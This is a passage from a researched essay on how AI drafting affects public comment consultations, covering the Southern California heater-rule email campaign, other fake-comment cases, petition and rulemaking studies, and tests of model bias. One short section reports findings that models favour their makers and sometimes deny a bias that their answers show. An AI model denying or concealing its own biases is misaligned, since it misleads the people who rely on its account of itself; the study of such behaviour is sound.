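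A researcher could test part of this with the White House file by comparing AI use in comments of similar length from technology companies and other organisations, which answered the same questions in the same five weeks. If the technology companies used AI much more, a share measured on an AI docket could not be applied to dockets on other subjects, and the FCC and student-aid figures could not be applied to AI dockets.

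## The campaign against Southern California's clean-air rules

The best-known American dispute over AI and public comments is about gas heaters. A central question is whether the people named on the comments sent them, which measuring the share of AI text does not show. The fullest account is GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the *Los Angeles Times* investigation that uncovered the campaign in February 2026.

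### The rules, the emails and the vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to cut nitrogen oxides, smog-forming gases that furnaces and water heaters emit. Takemura describes the plan in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, a March 2026 report for the clean-energy news site Canary Media. Manufacturers would have had targets for selling electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance sold. People could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

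Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran a campaign against the rules and hired CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for organised letter-writing and advertises it as "AI-powered". Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the *Times* when it asked who had paid for the campaign.

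He had said more the previous August in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, where he and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the campaign. CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its own database and generated over 20,000 messages to the district, about one for every 25 people. Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff objected that the emails were about the old version. CiviClick then ran a second round, which Klink said brought in three times as many emails as the first. If the 20,000 covers both rounds, the first produced about 5,000 and the second about 15,000.

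The district's board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. On 6 June 2025 it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

### What the district's check can support

Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address, though this would also happen if the company were forwarding messages for people who had agreed to send them.

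The staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. The district told Takemura that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch from so few replies.

The replies from five people can't support an estimate that 60% of the 20,000 emails, or 12,000, were unauthorised, even though three out of five is 60%. If the five were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 15% to 95%, or 3,000 to 19,000 emails.

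The five people who replied were not a random sample, because the other 167 didn't answer. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has much more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending the message. Even if only 17 of the 172 messages (10%) were unauthorised, the district would have received the same replies if three of those 17 people and two of the other 155 had answered. The bias could also run the other way, since an invented person can't reply. A denial can also be a mistake by someone who filled in an online form months earlier and has forgotten it.

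If the staff chose the 172 emails at random and all three people remembered correctly, the three denials suggest a rough minimum of 350 emails out of 20,000, since three of 172 is 1.7%. If the staff picked the messages that looked most suspicious, 350 could be too high.

Contacting all 20,000 people in the same way would produce about 580 replies at the same response rate, which would narrow the interval but leave the bias in place. It would be better to pick 100 senders at random and keep trying until nearly all had answered, which would give the unauthorised share to within about ten percentage points. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the district was considering a "more aggressive" check.

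A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, also contacted people on the list. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a *Fast Company* article, reports that he reached four people, and all four said they had not sent the emails. His results can't simply be added to the district's, because he had a stake in the answer and may not have chosen names at random. But they make it less likely that the denials came from just one or two forgetful people.

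### Whether a model wrote the emails

The records tie the emails to one paid campaign and one platform, and they don't show what wrote the text. GovTech's headline calls the comments "AI-generated", although the *Times* reporters wrote that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI. Other organisations then repeated the stronger claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote of "at least 20,000 AI-generated public comments". So did the Sierra Club in the subtitle of Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a press release that also concedes that the extent of the campaign is unknown. ("Astroturf" is paid or organised advocacy made to look like spontaneous public opinion.)

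Clevinger told the *Times* and Canary Media that CiviClick had not used AI tools in this campaign, though it offers them to clients. The company also denies sending any email without consent. CiviClick says its AI asks supporters questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and tailors an email to their answers. Emails made this way would have AI-generated wording but would be sent by real people.

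In the sponsored interview, Clevinger had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of standard form letters. That sounds like the work of a language model, but it doesn't contradict his denial, since ordinary software can personalize a letter by inserting a name, a town and one of several ready-made paragraphs.

The district reviewed the emails' language patterns and metadata (details such as the sending address) and did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. A corpus-level estimate like the one Liang and colleagues made for peer reviews would be a better test, because 20,000 emails are enough for one. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate, and it would show only how much of the wording came from AI.

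### Whether the emails changed the vote

Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but in what was effectively an advertisement for the company. Supporters of the rules also have a reason to blame the emails for the outcome, because a vote is easier to reopen if fraud decided it.

The board faced pressure beyond the emails. Klink later described them as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Southern California Gas and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write and testify against them. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) adds that opponents wrongly presented the rules as a ban on gas appliances. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the Trump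 administration's chief federal prosecutor in the region, warned the board that his office would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The gas industry had been in a legal fight with the district since December 2024, according to Futurism. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents there worried about the cost of new appliances and home upgrades.

Clevinger said his side had won by one vote, but the recorded margin was two. If one of the seven members who voted against the rules had switched, the vote would have tied 6–6, which would normally also have defeated the rules. The emails therefore decided the outcome only if they changed at least two members' votes, and nothing published so far shows whether they did.

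In March 2026, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign. None of the five had opened a formal investigation by the middle of that month, and no official inquiry appears to have published a conclusion since. The air district has been working on its comment process, and one option is to require human verification for every submission.

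### Similar cases

The air regulator for the San Francisco Bay Area received a much smaller batch of emails while considering rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business group, organised the campaign through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. A watchdog organisation obtained 85 of the emails under California's public records law. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), San Francisco Chronicle reporters confirmed for *‘This was forged’* that at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent. This is firmer evidence than the Southern California check produced, because the minimum of 12% (ten of 85) does not depend on who chose to reply.

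*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and that in spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The payment came after the *Chronicle*'s March report, so it is poor evidence that Chevron funded the emails. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

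In North Carolina, CiviClick's emails supported a gas pipeline. When two county commissioners answered messages that seemed to come from constituents, the constituents didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

In Ohio, some of the people named on comments against a solar farm may not exist. Canary Media reporters looked up the names on 34 of these comments in voter records and an online directory (WYSU, 2026). They could verify only one person in the town given, and a message to that person's email address bounced. The state board still refused the solar farm a permit because it "fails to serve the public interest" (Kowalski, *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*). Ohio's regulators have since done little about the problem, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

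The Ohio method has an advantage over the Southern California one because looking up names doesn't depend on anyone replying. It finds invented people but misses real people whose names someone else used without permission, so an agency would need both checks.

| Case | Messages | Evidence that the named people did not send them | Evidence that a language model wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California gas heaters | more than 20,000 | 3 of the 5 people who answered the district; all 4 whom a campaigner reached | none beyond the platform's advertising; the company denies it |
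| Bay Area air rules | 85 obtained | at least 10 confirmed cases | none beyond the platform's advertising |
| North Carolina pipeline | no published total | constituents of two commissioners | none beyond the platform's advertising |
| Ohio solar farm | 34 suspect comments | 33 names not found at the stated town | none |
| Net neutrality, 2017 | 22 million | about 18 million fakes | none, five years before ChatGPT |

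### Fakes without a language model

The last case in the table is by far the largest. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. Of the 22 million comments it received, about 18 million were fake, roughly 900 times the number of emails in the Southern California campaign. A single college student submitted millions of them, and half a million came from Russian email addresses. The magazine Governing reports that the broadband industry, which wanted fewer regulations, generated a large portion, and that 98.5% of the genuine comments favoured keeping the rules.

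New York's attorney general later fined "lead generators", companies that normally collect potential customers' contact details for marketers. They had impersonated millions of real people. They needed only lists of names and a program to submit the comments, so a language model would have made little difference to the number of fakes.

A model would have made the fakes harder to group, because programs that look for near-identical letters often compare short runs of words. A 100-word letter contains 98 overlapping runs of three words. If someone swaps one word in every ten for a synonym, each swap breaks three runs, so 68 survive. The two versions together contain 128 different runs and share 53% of them, which is still far more than two people writing independently would share. If someone changes every third word, no run survives, although the letter makes the same argument in the same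 order. A model asked to rewrite the letter for a retired teacher in Riverside, then for a landlord in Long Beach, would leave very little for the program to match.

Campaigns could vary their wording before language models existed. A template with ten gaps and three choices for each yields 59,049 versions, but the sentences around the gaps stay the same, so a matching program can still group them. Rewritten emails could be grouped by their arguments, but the groups would also include emails from people who reached the same view on their own.

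The remaining evidence comes from outside the text. In Southern California, staff became suspicious because of the volume of emails, the shared sending address and a few absurd errors. Klink had also taken public credit for the campaign. An organiser who spread the emails over many addresses and kept quiet afterwards would be much harder to find.

### Whether officials can tell

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested this in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They sent about 35,000 emails on policy issues (32,398, according to Governing) to more than 7,000 state legislators across the United States. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and people wrote the rest. Legislators replied to both kinds at almost the same rate.

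Governing's conclusion that legislative offices could not tell which emails were fake goes a little further than the experiment does. The researchers counted replies and did not ask anyone to guess which emails a machine had written. An office might suspect a machine and still send a polite answer, because replying takes little effort and ignoring a real voter could be worse. The result does show that any suspicions the offices had hardly affected whether they replied.

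Current models write much better letters than GPT-3, so officials today are probably even less able to tell from the prose alone whether a person wrote a letter. The North Carolina commissioners believed constituents had written the pipeline emails and learned otherwise only because they replied.

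## Whether machine drafting makes submissions alike

Machine drafting could leave officials with less to learn from comments, even if every comment came from a real person who meant it, because thousands of people might submit much the same text. Researchers call this homogenization, a fall in the variety of wording, arguments or positions across a set of texts.

People who worry that machine drafting makes submissions alike often treat three claims as one: that wording converges, that arguments converge, and that positions shift in one direction. Each can be true without the others. Suppose 100 nurses use a chatbot to comment on the proposed rule about diagnostic AI. If each gives it her own notes, the comments may share phrases and structure but still report 100 different incidents. If each types only a single line, the chatbot may give them all the same three objections in different words.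 And if it regularly softens "withdraw this rule" to "clarify section 4", it changes the nurses' position, even if the comments have little in common.

To show that wording converges, a researcher has to find that texts written with a model are more alike than texts on the same subjects written without one. To show that arguments converge, the researcher has to find fewer distinct points in the assisted texts, for the same number of writers. A shift in positions is the hardest to show, because it requires knowing what people would have said without help. The best evidence would be an experiment that gives a model to randomly chosen writers and compares their positions with those of the other writers.

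### A petition site adds a writing tool

The strongest evidence on wording comes from the petition site Change.org. In 2023 it introduced a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied its effects in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The United States, Britain and Canada got the full tool at the start of October 2023, but Australia got it in late December because of what the researchers call internal logistics. For eleven weeks, Australians therefore used the site without the full tool while people in similar countries had it.

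The researchers used difference-in-differences, measuring how much petitions changed in the three countries with the tool and subtracting the change in Australia over the same period. For example, if the typical petition had grown by 60 words in the three countries and by 6 in Australia, they would attribute 54 words to the tool. This works only if the countries would have followed the same trend without the tool. Their trends were in fact parallel before it arrived.

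Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. The vocabulary became more varied and the reading level rose by about one and a half school grades. "Stop" and "let" had been among the most common verbs in petition titles, and "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent.

To measure variety, the researchers converted each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that petitions with similar content got similar lists. They then averaged the similarity of every pair of petitions from the same country and week. Access to the tool raised this average by 0.056, or 23%, from 0.240 on a scale from −1 to 1. The petitions became more alike even though each one used a wider vocabulary.

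This average probably understates how alike the machine-written petitions were. If half the petitions came from the tool, only a quarter of all pairs would be two machine-written petitions. If those pairs accounted for the whole increase, their similarity would have to be about 0.22 higher than before (0.056 divided by 0.25), nearly double the old average.

The similarity score does not separate wording from arguments or subject matter, so a burst of petitions on one subject would also raise it. The Israel–Gaza war, which began in the first week of the study period, may have caused such a burst. Australians presumably wrote petitions about the war too, but not necessarily as many. The longer texts and new verbs are harder to explain by subject alone. Titles also used slightly less concrete language in 2024 than before the tool, which is a small sign that the substance became vaguer, but that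 comparison has no control country.

### What the detector's 9.4% means

Corpus and colleagues estimated the effect of having access to the tool, not of using it, so their main results don't depend on identifying machine-written petitions. To find out how many people used the tool, they also built a detector that combined a general AI detector with two clues specific to Change.org: a length of more than 100 words and an even number of line breaks.

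In a sample of 417 petitions, the detector flagged 9.4% of those from before the tool and 53.3% of those from after it. The 9.4% are mostly false positives. In early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, the detector flagged 8.8% of all petitions, and hardly any of those can have come from a chatbot. The length clue may explain some of the false positives, since the median petition was already 110 words long, so more than half of human petitions would have met it.

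The developers' own test had suggested far fewer errors. On 674 petitions, about half written by the tool and half by people, the detector was 99% accurate and missed none of the machine-written ones, which implies that it wrongly flagged only 1% or 2% of the human ones. Those human petitions also came from the period before the tool, so it is hard to see why the detector flagged a share several times larger in the full collection.

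The earlier correction for classifier errors lowers 53.3% to about 49%, using 8.8% as the false positive rate and assuming that the detector caught every machine-written petition. In the last week before Australia got the tool, the detector flagged 67.9% of petitions in the three countries that had it and 27.7% in Australia, or about 65% and 21% after the same correction. The Australians were presumably using ChatGPT or something similar, so the study compares heavy with lighter use of AI. The difference between petitions written with and without a model is therefore probably larger than the study's estimates.

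### Better writing, no better results

Fourteen graduate students rated the 417 petitions. Those from after the launch scored higher, at 3.43 versus 2.73 for writing quality and 3.12 versus 2.46 for persuasiveness. These comparisons have no Australian control, so the differences may partly reflect the general spread of chatbots.

The petitions did no better. The share that received a comment from a supporter within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3. The researchers also followed people who wrote two petitions. When only the second was written with access to the tool, its odds of getting a comment were 25% lower than the first one's. Corpus and colleagues take this as further evidence that AI access is associated with worse outcomes. But the odds fell 34% for people who had the tool both times, so getting the tool probably wasn't the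 cause.

The researchers offer three possible explanations for the lack of improvement. The drafts may be more polished without having more substance, readers may suspect AI and trust the petition less, or authors may feel less attached to a petition they barely wrote and not share it with friends. Sharing matters a great deal on Change.org, where most supporters seem to arrive through social media or personal contacts, but not in a consultation, where officials read comments whether or not the author promotes them. The null result therefore does not show that a polished comment would fail to persuade an official.

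The tool did not increase the number of people writing petitions either. That is weak evidence about public comments, because the home page did not advertise the tool during those weeks and people found it only after starting a petition.

### Matching 42.3 million comments to rules

Unlike petitions, which have no fixed agenda, comments on a proposed rule respond to particular provisions, so researchers can compare their arguments as well as their wording. Alexander Spangher of Stanford University and colleagues built *DOCKET* to do this. It contains 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. The researchers have not yet matched the 30.6 million FCC comments to rules, so their analysis uses comments to the other agencies, about 8.3 million of which had usable text.

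The researchers had a language model split each proposed rule into provisions, such as a single requirement or ban. They grouped near-identical comments, and a second model broke one comment from each group into claims, each making one point. A search program then found the claims closest in meaning to each provision. A smaller model, trained for the purpose, discarded unlikely pairs, and GPT-5 mini decided whether each remaining claim addressed the provision. This produced about a million links between claims and provisions. They linked agencies' published responses to comments in much the same way.

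The researchers checked their method against the FCC's 2017 net neutrality decision, which cites individual comments. The method found 88% of the matches that an earlier researcher had established from those citations. The exact instructions to the model mattered a lot. At first, GPT-5 mini agreed with the known answers only 67% of the time, because it treated a comment and a response that took opposite sides as unrelated. Agreement rose to 96% when the researchers told it that disagreement counts as addressing the point.

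People's comments differ widely by sender. Economic arguments make up 63% of industry's claims, and legal ones make up 67% of law firms' claims. Labor unions write mostly about safety (39%) and economics (30%), while individuals spread their claims over the environment, health, fairness and other subjects. Agencies use some of what they receive, and adopted the commenter's wording for about 14% of a sample of 1,000 claims linked to final rules. If models pushed everyone toward the same arguments, agencies would lose some of this material.

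### Models comment on real proposals

To test whether models produce the same range of points as the public, the researchers picked 558 rulemakings with 5 to 100 proposed provisions and at least three matched claims. They gave the provisions to five models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two of Meta's Llama models) and asked each to list the comments the public was likely to submit.

They then compared each model claim with what people had written about the same proposal. A program picked out up to three human claims closest in meaning to it, and GPT-4o mini labelled each pair as making the same point, a related point, a different point or an opposing one. Only "same" counted as a match. GPT-5 mini, for instance, produced about 47 claims per rulemaking, and people had made roughly nine of them. Across the five models, 18% to 30% of claims matched a human one, and the models produced 27%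 to 40% of the claims that people had made.

A low match rate does not mean that the unmatched claims were bad. More than half of the models' claims made a new point on a subject that people had raised, and that point could be useful or empty. Half of the rulemakings had 48 or fewer human claims, and one had only three, so even a sensible point could easily have no match. The main results give no equivalent figure for people, so it is unclear whether one commenter's points would match the others' much more often.

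The kinds of claims are better evidence on whether arguments would converge.

| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agency to modify a provision | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose a provision outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support a provision | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Appeal to values such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draw on personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

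Procedural arguments include complaints that a provision is unclear or lacks detail on how it would work. Models can make such complaints about almost any provision, and they commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions in a proposal, while all the human commenters together addressed 46%. GPT-5 mini made roughly the same number of claims whether the public had made three claims about a proposal or more than 12,000.

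Some of this comes from the prompt, which asked for "a concrete point about a specific provision" and encouraged references to particular requirements and thresholds. A model following those instructions will suggest changes to details rather than tell the agency to drop the rule. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter opposing the rule will get one, as the George Washington University test with ChatGPT showed. The table shows what a model produces when nobody tells it what to argue.

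The models imitated the form of public comments much better than their content. When the researchers asked for full comments, 65% to 82% of the kinds of argument and features of style in the models' comments also appeared in human ones. But only 1% of the models' claims cited a statute, compared with 16% of people's. Telling a model to argue from the law raised its rate to 86%, but the researchers think these citations are probably invented, like South Africa's references.

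### Whose side the models took

The researchers also measured which commenters the models agreed with. They took the pairs in which a model and a person made either the same point or opposing points, and calculated

agreement = same / (same + opposing)

If a model made the same point as unions in 48 pairs and the opposite point in 52, its agreement with unions would be 0.48. "Government" in the table below means the state and local bodies and other public agencies that commented, not the agency proposing the rule.

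| | Government | Industry | Labor unions | All commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Other people who commented | too few pairs | 0.77 | too few pairs | 0.75 |

Four of the five models agreed most with government. Four agreed least with unions, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed least with expert organisations. The gap in agreement was smallest for GPT-5, the most capable of the five, so it may be even smaller in today's stronger models.

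These results do not establish a bias against unions, because other people disagree with unions too. *DOCKET* says in its main text that models disagree with them even more than people do, but concludes in its appendix that the available comparisons don't support this. One comparison has only six pairs involving unions. In the other, which tested claims from different rulemakings at the same agency, people agreed with unions 14% of the time and with the other groups 23% to 36% of the time. The appendix is more convincing because it contains the evidence. The models seem to side with the typical commenter, who doesn't make the safety demands that unions make.

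The prompt probably also affected agreement. It included an instruction to consider the perspectives of industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts, so the models would naturally argue both sides of some questions. Of the human claims on which the models made the same or the opposing point, they made both points for 18%, and for unions' claims the figure was 33%. The "opposing" label is also unreliable, because four other models that rechecked a sample of those labels confirmed only 18% to 33% of them. Two of these models, run on all the pairs, still found the lowest agreement with unions.

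The researchers then had the models write as seven kinds of commenter, including a union, a law firm and an ordinary citizen. The union prompt told the model to focus on worker safety and fair labor standards and to cite experience on the job. Pooled over all seven roles, agreement with unions rose by five points for GPT-4o mini, hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and fell by five points for GPT-5. A model writing as a union was barely more likely to match what unions had written than a model writing in another role. The roles did change which side the model took. GPT-5, for instance, agreed with unions 76% of the time when writing as a government body and 51% when writing as an individual.

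Giving GPT-5 facts from other public comments worked better than giving it a role. The facts raised the share of its claims that matched a human claim from 18.1% to 24.7%. The models seem to have needed information about what each group knows and wants more than instructions about whom to represent.

### A person drafting with help

A commenter who uses a chatbot usually supplies some of that information. The nurse's notes about a missed case of sepsis describe the kind of personal experience that GPT-5 mini almost never produced. Her comment may sound like other people's, but she has chosen the argument. The benchmark results are closest to what would happen if people submitted comments generated from one-line prompts, and even those prompts usually say which side to take.

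How much a person adds also depends on how much they edit the draft. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. One of three chatbots turned each person's rating, bullet points or paragraph into a finished paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. Perhaps the drafts usually matched their opinions, but a person who had given only a rating was accepting reasons the chatbot had chosen. If many people did this, their reasons would start to look alike.

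Controlled experiments show that an assistant can also move people's positions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant set to favour one side. Its suggestions moved both their writing and the opinions they reported afterwards towards that side.

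*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 1,291 writing sessions and 19 interviews. Reading and evaluating suggestions took up much of the effort that people would otherwise have put into thinking of their own points. The writers did not notice any influence and felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text. An agency therefore couldn't detect such a shift by asking commenters whether the comment reflects their views, since they would sincerely say yes.

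These experiments show that a one-sided assistant can shift opinions in one direction. Whether ordinary chatbots do so depends on whether they favor one side, and whether different companies' chatbots favor the same side.

### Further apart but more polite

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) found movement in both directions in real political discussion. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, comparing the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. They placed each comment between liberal and conservative by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured in Congress in 2021.

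After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, each by 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most comments are so close to the middle that this shift moved a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Toxic language declined slightly. The researchers think models tend to write replies that agree with the post the user is answering. People mostly reply to those they already agree with, so such replies would reinforce both camps while keeping the tone polite.

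This explanation depends on a weak method for identifying AI text. Wang and colleagues labelled a comment as AI-assisted if an old OpenAI detector scored it among the 30% least human-looking. By that definition, 30% of comments are AI-assisted no matter how many people used a model. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although about three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT. The replies that seemed to echo the original post may just have been longer and more fluent than the rest.

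The overall shift doesn't depend on these labels, and it did not appear when the researchers tested false release dates three weeks, six months or a year before ChatGPT actually came out. But everyone got ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no equivalent of Australia, and something else could have changed that winter. It is also surprising that positions moved almost immediately, when few people can have been using a chatbot to write comments that averaged 34 words.

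If the finding holds, it is evidence against the claim that models push everyone's position the same way. It may still matter for consultations, because a commenter who pastes an agency's proposal into a chatbot is also asking it to respond to someone else's text. If the chatbot tends to agree with what it reads, its draft would favour the proposal. GPT-5 mini's low rate of outright opposition fits this guess, but the prompt could also explain it.

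### Do models lean on AI regulation?

Companies that make chatbots have a direct financial interest in AI rules, and people use those chatbots to comment on the rules. A bias in the chatbots would therefore matter more on this subject than on fishing quotas. We found no published test of models' positions on AI regulation, and studies of related questions have reached different conclusions.

*POW* (2025) found that most models take left-leaning, liberal positions by default, and that newer models from most companies do so more strongly. In the United States such views often go with support for regulating business, so a model with this lean might favour stricter AI rules.

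Models' answers also seem to favor AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Most of the recommendation lists included AI, usually in first place. When the researchers changed only a job's title, from a non-AI one to a closely matched AI one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. Favoring AI careers is different from opposing AI regulation, but a model that overrates AI's benefits might also overstate the drawbacks of restricting it.

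Two studies tested whether models favour the company that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down controversies in the news about their own makers. On its scale, 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude models are biased towards Anthropic. The paper suggests that this is an unintended side effect of the constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, which discusses Anthropic's mission and its role in making the transition to powerful AI safe. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself, which is consistent with the difference between the two companies' models.

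Even a model biased towards its maker would not necessarily argue against regulation. A company may support rules that it already meets and its competitors don't, and the companies disagree about what the law should require. If each chatbot favoured its own maker, comments would shift in different directions depending on which chatbot people used.

Asking the models directly would not settle the question. *Value Leakage* found that models sometimes deny a bias that is clear across many of their answers, and that their written reasoning often states an intention to be balanced. A better test would be to write neutral notes for several hundred imaginary commenters on a proposed AI rule, then make a second version in which the rule covers another technology, with everything else unchanged. Models from several companies would turn both versions into comments, and readers who didn't know the purpose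 would judge whether each comment asked for a stricter or looser rule. If models asked for stricter rules in 60% of drafts about the other technology and 50% of those about AI, about 400 drafts of each kind would normally be enough to detect the difference.

*DOCKET*'s benchmark can't easily show whether machine drafting makes submissions on AI policy alike, because it covers only proposed rules, and much of the federal consultation on AI has been through requests for information.

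## What machine drafting does to the legitimacy of a consultation

People might trust a consultation less if language models wrote much of the text it collected, even if the models changed nobody's arguments or positions. A consultation is legitimate if the people who must live with the decision, including those who lost, have good reason to accept how the agency reached it. Whether machine drafting weakens that legitimacy depends on what the comments are for. Comments give officials facts and objections they lack, let the people affected speak to those writing the rule, and give a rough idea of how strongly people feel. In the United States, they also become part of the record that a judge reads if someone sues.

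### Facts and objections

A sound objection is useful to an agency whoever worded it. If a nurse submits a chatbot-drafted comment showing that the proposed rule on diagnostic AI contradicts an existing one on patient records, the agency has learned something. The danger is that chatbots can also invent material. Anyone can look up a doubtful reference, as News24 did in South Africa, but an official can't easily check a story about a patient.

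Officials complain more often about volume, because software that groups identical comments misses those that a model has reworded for each sender. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, said one agency used a deduplication tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At two minutes each, reading 30,000 comments takes 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one person. If a model had reworded every comment, the tool might have left all 300,000, which would take one person five years to read.

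Agencies can respond with software of their own. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the clippings by category. Language software now does the same job quickly. A program that groups comments by argument could put most of the reworded letters into one pile. That pile would also include letters from people who had reached the same view on their own and had something to add, so staff would need to read more than one letter from each pile. The volume of comments burdens agencies, but they can reduce that burden if they have the tools and the staff.

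### A voice for the people affected

One objection to machine-written submissions is that they don't express the sender's own view. A comment matters partly because it comes from a particular person, and if a model generated both the words and the reasons, the sender has contributed only a name.

People have always had others write for them. Lawyers write companies' submissions, staff write senators' letters, and union members sign templates they didn't write. Nobody concludes that the company or the union member has no view. A submission is someone's own if they know what it contains and stand behind it.

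This is a good reply when the sender does know. A lawyer asks what the client wants and has to answer to the client if the letter gets it wrong. A chatbot given a one-line prompt supplies the reasons itself, and in the British experiment on political proposals, people left most of the chatbot drafts unedited. Some may not have been able to explain the text a week later. An agency can sometimes check by replying to the sender, as the North Carolina commissioners did.

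Some people would not submit a comment if they couldn't use a language model to write it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, notes that these tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. They also help people who have no lawyer or don't write English easily.

The analysis describes a British service called Objector, which scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection by likely impact, and writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning process to oppose the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. Experts warned that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt. They may be right, but if the system copes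 only because most people can't work out how to object, it was already missing some valid objections.

This kind of help can also remove the most useful part of a comment. If the nurse asks a chatbot to make her letter more professional, the missed case of sepsis may become a general remark about patient safety. An agency could avoid some of this by inviting people to send rough notes in any language and translating them itself. The originals would stay in the docket so that anyone could check the translations.

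### How strongly people feel

Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the California bill, told Planning Magazine that public engagement depends on some friction, because the effort of commenting shows that an issue matters to someone. If AI reduces that effort to zero, he asked, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

Suppose 100,000 people hear about a proposed rule and 1,000 of them care strongly about it. If a comment takes an hour to write, perhaps 30% of those 1,000 send one, along with 0.1% of everyone else. The agency receives about 400 comments, three-quarters of them from people who care strongly. If a comment takes two minutes and nobody's feelings about the rule have changed, perhaps 60% of the 1,000 send one, along with 3% of everyone else. The agency then receives about 3,570 comments, roughly nine times as many, but only 600 of them (17%) come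 from people who care strongly.

Form letters had the same effect long before chatbots, because clicking a button on a campaign's website is even quicker than writing a prompt. But officials could recognise a form letter and allow for the few seconds each sender had spent on it. A letter tailored by a model looks as if the sender spent an hour on it, so officials can no longer tell which letters took effort. This seems to me the stronger version of Cabaldon's worry.

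Officials may also have no reason to count letters. Notice and comment is not a vote, and an agency that defended a technical rule by citing the number of letters in its favour would be on weak legal ground. Cabaldon's worry applies more to bodies that respond to public pressure, such as the Southern California air board, which could hardly ignore so many emails. Such a board has good reason to want to know how many residents object, though even before ChatGPT a poll would have been a better measure than the emails it received.

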